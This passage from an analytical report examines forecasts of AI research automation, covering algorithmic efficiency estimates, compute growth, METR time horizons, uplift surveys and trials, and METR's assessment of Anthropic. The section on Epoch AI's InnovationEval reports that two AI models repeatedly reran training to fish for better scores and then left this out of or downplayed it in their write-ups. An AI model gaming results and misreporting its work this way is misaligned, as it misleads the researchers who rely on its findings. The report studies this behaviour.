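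*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a way to check such guesses. It describes a laboratory with today's chips but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with far more and faster researchers to make much more. This is a good argument against the view that labour hardly matters, but it can't rule out a ceiling on the gains from adding labour. At an elasticity of 0.71, a tenth of the labour makes research four times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster.

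### How fast algorithms have improved

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as improvements in software that let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Estimates of its rate vary widely, mostly because researchers mean different things by "the same capability".

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models by how well they predicted text. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations to see where such gains came from. In a separate study that year, they tracked the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, excluding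 the effect of better hardware. Greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress for useful work such as software engineering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, combines many tests into one capability scale.

| What stays the same | Estimate by | Efficiency gain per year |
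|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09× |
| Text prediction | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× |
| Score on a science test, by cost of running the model | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2× |
| Performance on useful tasks | Greenblatt | 4.5× |
| Position on a scale built from many tests | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× |

A measure based on text prediction would miss much of the recent improvement in AI models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures.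 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict text equally well, but score 130 and 140.5 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 12 points lower.

Better data is another source of disagreement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes most of the progress in text prediction since 2019 to data rather than new model designs. If so, automated researchers could speed up that progress by producing better data, and some of that work needs few large experiments.

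### Gains that appear only at large scale

The lowest figure in the table comes from splitting one large gain into two parts. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The largest of these was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, its advantage over the older design was about 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. The advantage was about 91-fold when extrapolated to the scale at which the Transformer first appeared in 2017.

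This matters because training runs could not grow much during an intelligence explosion if the number of chips were fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but argues that the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time. In an invented example, a company trains two models a year apart, using 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. The improvement is 2.5-fold when the size of the training run is held at 10^25 operations.

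The growth rate behind a 2.5-fold gain is about a quarter lower than the one behind a 3.3-fold gain, so the correction would lower r by about a quarter. That could decide the outcome, because the central estimates of r are close to 1. Measuring every few months would make the correction smaller. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements needed to replace the invented numbers.

Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is strong evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger final training runs, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need more chips, because Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing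 by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year, to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### How fast would be fast enough

Greenblatt's formula can be used to estimate how fast algorithms would have to improve for a software intelligence explosion. Staff at the leading companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year and experiment compute about 3.7-fold. With exponents of 0.55 for staff and 0.45 for compute, research effort has therefore grown about 2.9-fold a year. On fixed chips, better algorithms would add labour but no experiment compute, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only 2^0.55, or 46%. For the loop to sustain itself, algorithmic efficiency would need to have been improving nearly sevenfold a year.

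Every rate in the table is below that, though the highest comes close. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies, which would be enough. The threshold is very uncertain. It drops to about fourfold if labour's exponent is 0.7 and rises to about 50-fold if it is 0.3. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives labour a weight of one third, which would put the threshold at about 33-fold.

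### Training time and smaller experiments

Training a new model can take months, and adding researchers doesn't by itself make it faster. Eth and Davidson consider this one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the limited number of experiments that a fixed supply of chips can run at once. They reply that better algorithms also shorten training. If efficiency improves fourfold between one model and the next, a company can use half of the gain to train a better model and half to finish sooner. A three-month run is then followed by runs of six weeks, three weeks and so on, and all of them together take less than six months. However, each model improves by less than it would have if the company had used the whole gain to improve quality.

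Developers can make some improvements without building a new model, by giving an existing one better tools and instructions or continuing its reinforcement learning. Larger data centres also help. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a run that takes three months at the largest site today would take less than one month at the largest site a year from now.

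Companies can also run smaller experiments. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size, it can do 1,000 of them with the computing power of one full-size run. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected abundant AI labour to get much more out of limited computing power by running smaller experiments. They thought it could also remove subtle bugs that ruin experiments, stop unpromising runs early and choose projects that need no large tests. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were.

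Most of these savings can be made only once. If a tenth of experiments fail because of bugs, removing every bug gives a company only 11% more useful experiments. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Methods that help mainly at large scale make this harder. If a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a large one, a researcher who sees only the small run may dismiss the gain as noise. Several small runs of different sizes could reveal the trend. They would have done so for the Transformer, whose advantage more than quadrupled between 10^15 and 10^17 operations.

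### Why the late 2030s are different

It is reasonable to assume a fixed stock of chips for an explosion that lasts a few months, but not for the 13 years to the end of 2039. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth will probably slow, because sales are now rising more slowly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

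Even 2.5-fold annual growth can't continue to 2039, when it would have multiplied sales about 150,000 times. Spending would limit it first. If Anthropic's annual spending of almost $40 billion kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $40 trillion in 2031, more than the United States now produces in a year. But chips also improve, and Tadepalli cites gains of about 1.3-fold a year in the computing power that a given sum buys. At that rate, even if spending stayed flat, companies would be buying about 30 times as much computing power a year by the end of 2039.

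More chips allow more experiments, but they don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case in which experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. In that case, halving the growth rate of experiment compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. If the model is right, and spending levels off around 2030 before AI can do most of the research, progress could be slower in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

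Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, the number of AI researchers that companies can run will grow faster than the number of experiments they can do, and experiments will become the scarcer input.

Over a decade, AI could also increase the supply of chips, in two ways:

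- **Chip design.** AI designs chips that do more calculations for the same money and electricity. Those chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, which lead to better AI and then to better chips. Existing factories can make many of the new designs, so the delay is the time it takes to design, test and manufacture a chip.
- **Chip production.** AI helps to build and run more chip factories, power plants and the machines that equip them. This loop is slower, because it involves construction and long supply chains, but it can increase the number of chips and not only their quality.

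Complementarity is a much weaker objection to an explosion that includes these loops, because if researchers and chips both increase tenfold, research effort does too, whatever the elasticity between them. With the same growth rates and exponents as before, and Tadepalli's central estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, software alone falls well short of a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration would sustain itself if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also led to about 50% more computing power. This condition is demanding because the extra computing power would have to result from AI's own progress and arrive without long delays.

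In the next two years, companies will depend mostly on factories that already exist or are under construction, so an explosion by the end of 2028 would have to come almost entirely from software. An explosion in the late 2030s could use several generations of AI-designed chips and factories that nobody has planned yet. It would probably build up more slowly, at the pace of manufacturing.

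## Automated engineering and the speed-up measured so far

Even a company with plenty of chips needs someone to turn each research idea into a working experiment, and in an intelligence explosion AI would have to do this work. It would write the code, run it on thousands of chips, find out why it crashed and start again, for days or weeks without a person's help. Researchers have measured this capability more than any other that an explosion needs, and it is probably the one that AI is closest to having.

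### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of it is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the method into three steps. Experts first do a range of tasks while METR records how long each one takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates how a model's chance of success depends on the human time. Finally, METR finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The relationship is an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form looks like this:

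chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and b = 1 would complete half of all eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. For someone who needs 80% reliability, it is therefore a two-hour model. The hours measure how long a person would take, and the model itself might finish in ten minutes.

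According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, close to the 131 days that Tadepalli used to estimate r_C. At that pace, the length of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate would grow from a day's work to a month's work in about a year and a half.

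### Why the measurement is getting harder

METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026. In the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. One reason is that METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that the original tasks took experts from a few seconds to several hours or more. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

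Suppose, for example, that a test has 20 tasks, each of which takes a person eight hours, and b is again 1. A model's estimated horizon is 72 hours if it completes 18 of them and 152 hours if it completes 19. One task, which might come down to luck or a badly written instruction, more than doubles the estimate. Any single figure for the newest models therefore has a very wide margin of error.

Longer tasks would help, and METR has added some, but their lengths are estimates because timing an expert on a month-long task costs a month of pay and yields one data point. Newsroom America reports that METR also added more open-ended work, on which models did worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

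Results on the tasks that are easiest to score may also overstate progress, because developers can train models on anything a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

Even if forecasters could measure the horizon perfectly, they would not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

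### Timing people with and without AI

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, is more directly relevant. METR measured it between February and June 2025 by letting experienced open-source developers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and not on others, and found that AI made them about 20% slower.

That result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Its estimates were that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, but METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably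 time people who had several AI agents working at once.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if the developers it helps most refuse to take part. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. If the first half refuse, the measured speed-up will be only 1.1 times.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a finished model extra training) run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot used a single task with a clear score and compared only the two models, so the uplift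 over working without AI would be 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6 already provided.

### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys cost less than trials and give much higher estimates of the speed-up. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before. A July 2026 research note from METR raises the possibility that AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. Someone who writes code 20 times as fast, but whose code is worth a tenth as much, produces twice as much value per hour as before.

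People may also misjudge their own speed. METR's staff, who knew that earlier studies had found gaps between perceived and actual productivity, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR considered the company's survey of its own staff weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions.

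### Forecasting the Automated Coder from uplift

The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers uplift to time horizons as a basis for forecasting the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, so what remains is the part that AI adds. The time left is then:

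months to go = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coding uplift was 2, that the Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20, and that the amount AI adds (uplift minus one) would double every 5 months. On these estimates, that amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

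All three inputs are uncertain. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated METR's 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value and also considered an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the average answer was 4. For the doubling time, he started from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, rose 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because other forecasters thought progress was slower.

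The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level. If staff always overstate what AI adds by a factor of three, the doubling time is unaffected. It would be wrong only if their exaggeration had grown over time, which is possible in a company where enthusiasm for AI is growing.

The full model puts U* at 32, but the forecasters think the true figure is a little lower, because a company can also use AI to complete coding tasks in less efficient ways. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows:

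| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 12 months | 20 | November 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

All of these dates are long before the end of 2039. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive after 2039 only if the doubling time were more than three years. So anyone who doubts that AI will automate coding by then should expect the trend to break, not just to be slower than the surveys suggest. It could break if AI remained unable to do some part of the job. If people still had to do a tenth of the coding work unaided, uplift could never exceed 10.

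The forecasters allow for this to different degrees in their overall estimates, which also consider time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three sets of dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
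| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but Lifland's last date is 40 years after Kokotajlo's. The group's August dates were slightly earlier than its previous ones, and in November it moved them much earlier, mainly because of a study of a single company. The group now expects even the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after the Automated Coder in its model, to arrive in 2027. That makes Lifland's median for the Automated Coder at least two years earlier than it was in August.

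### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts with how fast the company's models are improving, then examines how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

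The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

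The scores may also have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with such a jump and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump could therefore account for a good part of the factor of 1.9, but not all of it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Applying that share to the central estimate gives a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate. Applying it to the all-developer estimate gives only a 1.3-fold speed-up.

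Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about them.

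Bot Mutiny also lists some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a role and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contributions. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

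In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

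The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

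1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Training runs did not start growing faster, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they normally provide two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, and if they provide half, 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. A pace 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
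3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each later improvement takes more work. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift might need to be about 10.

We can check the third step with figures from earlier sections. Research effort has grown about 2.9-fold a year while progress stayed roughly steady, so a company whose algorithms are three months ahead of the old schedule needs about 1.3 times as much effort to keep up its pace. Since effort rises with the square root of labour, that takes 1.7 times the labour. If the uplift starts at 6.25, the middle of the range (2.5 squared), the required labour uplift rises to about 10.6 at three months ahead of schedule and about 18 at six months. Because this requirement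 keeps rising, an acceleration becomes harder to attribute to AI labour alone the longer it lasts.

As in Greenblatt's formula, the 10 refers to how fast the staff work, not to how many there are. Cotra notes that the result fits informal polls of Anthropic's staff on the company's messaging system, in which they reported an uplift of about 12 in October 2026.

METR's July note gives a lower figure for the same relationship. METR guesses that overall research and development would double in speed at a researcher uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's exponents also give somewhat lower figures than Cotra's at the second step, about 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9.

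### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning and published an explainer supporting METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he explains why he changed his mind about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

His first objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicted, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithms would improve 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45) and overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no help from AI.

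If labour alone explains a 1.9-fold pace, the formula implies that AI provided an uplift of about 4.7, ignoring the effect of easy ideas running out. If experiment compute also doubled, the implied uplift is only 2.7.

Tadepalli has no direct evidence that experiment compute grew this much, but he argues that it would be strange if it hadn't, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he estimates that accounting for this growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

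The argument is good, though it complicates the idea of a share. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. But a software intelligence explosion could not rely on extra chips, so Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one when considering such an explosion.

Another objection concerns the polls. Researchers would probably reject the consequences of an uplift of 12 if someone spelled them out. Even an uplift of 7, the figure Tadepalli had used in his explainer, implies that Anthropic should prefer losing either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute to giving up its best AI models. The 98% fits the assumption that a research team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so that making everyone 7 times as fast is worth a staff 49 times as large. The 91% follows from Greenblatt's exponents.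 At an uplift of 12, the same assumptions give 95% of experiment compute and more than 99% of researchers.

Tadepalli suggests why people might report such numbers sincerely. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a full working week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one short stretch of work that suited AI, so it is weak evidence of his speed-up over the rest of the year. The wording may also matter, since someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an increase of 1,100%.

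OpenAI has asked its researchers about such trades. Tadepalli says the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, and their agreement is reassuring. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 1.3 speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

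However, the OpenAI question compares new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the uplift over working without AI would be 1.3 times whatever GPT-5.2 provided. GPT-5.2 is still close to the right baseline for explaining an acceleration since late 2025, because it dates from December of that year. The survey's main limitation is that it describes a different company.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models have caught up with the leaders on public tests. If internal AI were the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence at best, since Google has vast computing resources and nobody outside the company knows how good its internal models were.

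### How far the measurements conflict

The published figures run from a slowdown to a 12-fold speed-up, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Evidence | Compared with | Who or what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | No AI | Open-source developers | About 20% slower |
| METR trial, from August 2025 | No AI | Open-source developers | 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low |
| METR survey, published May 2026 | No AI | Respondents' own estimates | Speed 3, value 1.4 to 2 |
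| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | No AI | Staff's own estimates | 4 |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | No AI | Staff's own estimates | 12 |
| OpenAI survey, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Trades researchers would accept | About 1.3 |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | One engineering task | 1.8 |

The last two rows are the most informative about recent progress, and they are compatible. The pilot covers one engineering task, chosen partly because it is easy to score, while the OpenAI question covers everything a research team does. If engineering took up about half of the team's time, a model that made it 1.8 times as fast would make the whole job 1.3 times as fast.

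The polls are much harder to reconcile with the rest. An uplift of 12 in October would be three times what Anthropic's staff reported in April. It would also mean that AI had sped up almost every part of their work, including the parts where METR found models weak. The material Anthropic removed probably includes the evidence that could resolve this. Until more of that material is public, METR's finding that progress has sped up is better supported than its estimate of AI's share.

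### When engineering would stop being the limit

AI has not reached that point. In September 2026 METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with clear scores but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The later assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Outside AI companies, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

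The most direct sign of change would be agents that take a project of several weeks from a description to a result the research team uses, without anyone repairing the code along the way. A company could count how often this happens. It could also ask the OpenAI survey's question about software engineers alone, to find out how many of them it would give up rather than go without AI. By definition, the Automated Coder arrives when the company would give up all of them.

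Another sign would be that faster coding stopped making research faster. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a research team's time. Doubling the speed of engineering makes the whole team 43% faster. Once engineering is 20 times as fast, it takes up 7% of the team's time, and doubling its speed again makes the team less than 4% faster. A company could test this by giving a better coding model to half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how much research they finish over several months.

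If the better model made little difference, the next step would be to check whether the chips were busy. A long queue of experiments ready to run would mean that computing power was the limit. If chips stood idle while people argued about what to run next, the limit would be the choice of experiments.

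## Research taste: deciding which experiments to run

Suppose two companies have the same chips and the same AI engineers. Each runs 100 experiments a month, and the code works every time. The first company finds ten improvements worth keeping and the second finds two. Since their engineering is equally good, the difference is research taste. The first company chose better experiments, or it learned more from the ones that failed.

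Researchers use taste to pick a problem, think of possible solutions, decide which to try first and how big a test each one deserves, and interpret the results. Interpretation is hard because a failed experiment can mean that the idea is bad or that one setting was wrong. A researcher who can't tell which will drop good ideas and spend weeks on bad ones.

Research taste should matter more as coding gets easier. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips, and that good ideas can then be worth much more than good execution.

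### Putting a number on taste

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats taste as the value a project gets from each experiment, so research output is roughly the number of experiments multiplied by their average value. Faster coding lets a project run more experiments, but only until its chips are fully used. After that, better taste is the main way to get more out of the same chips. Doubling the value of every experiment would make algorithms improve twice as fast, while doubling experiment compute would make them improve 1.37 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula.

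The model compares AI's research taste with the spread among human researchers. Its Superintelligent AI Researcher, a stage beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher, leads the best human researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median. Suppose the best human researcher gets four times as much from an experiment as the median one. If doubling the lead means multiplying by four twice, the Superintelligent AI Researcher would get 16 times as much as the best human from the same chips.

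In the model, the time between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly it improves from there. Progress could later accelerate through better taste alone, without better coding or more chips, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 50% more research than the one before. If AI's taste improves by 60% with each doubling, the next doubling takes 6% less time and progress accelerates. If taste improves by only 40%, the next doubling takes 7% more time and progress slows.

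The forecasters expect any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better taste. They also describe many of the model's inputs as intuitive guesses. The few direct tests of AI's research judgement measure how far an AI model gets when left alone with a research problem, and they don't yield a value per experiment.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, were each asked to beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour)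 and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only what the task allowed, it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

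Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average, so a useless method can appear to work. A company that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, which would take up the time the agents were supposed to save.

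Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and executing them remain obstacles. But Fable 5.1's decision to give up also looks like poor taste, because the method works and a researcher who trusted it would have searched for the mistake in the experiments.

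InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, a success that people chose to publish. Many human attempts at new training methods presumably fail and are never published. Nobody knows how often people would do better than 15%, because no group of researchers has tried from the same starting point with the same 3,000 hours.

### Two questions without a score to beat

The models in Epoch AI's test had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research that has no such number. They gave an AI agent the main question of a paper that wasn't public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's work.

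The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first paper's question was whether a developer could split a language model's personality into separate traits and adjust each one by changing the model's internal numbers. The second paper's question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, GPU time for experiments and web access.

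The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The colleagues' median estimate had been a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong when they tested those ideas. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, got encouraging results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it argued that no such alarm was possible and reported that as its finding.

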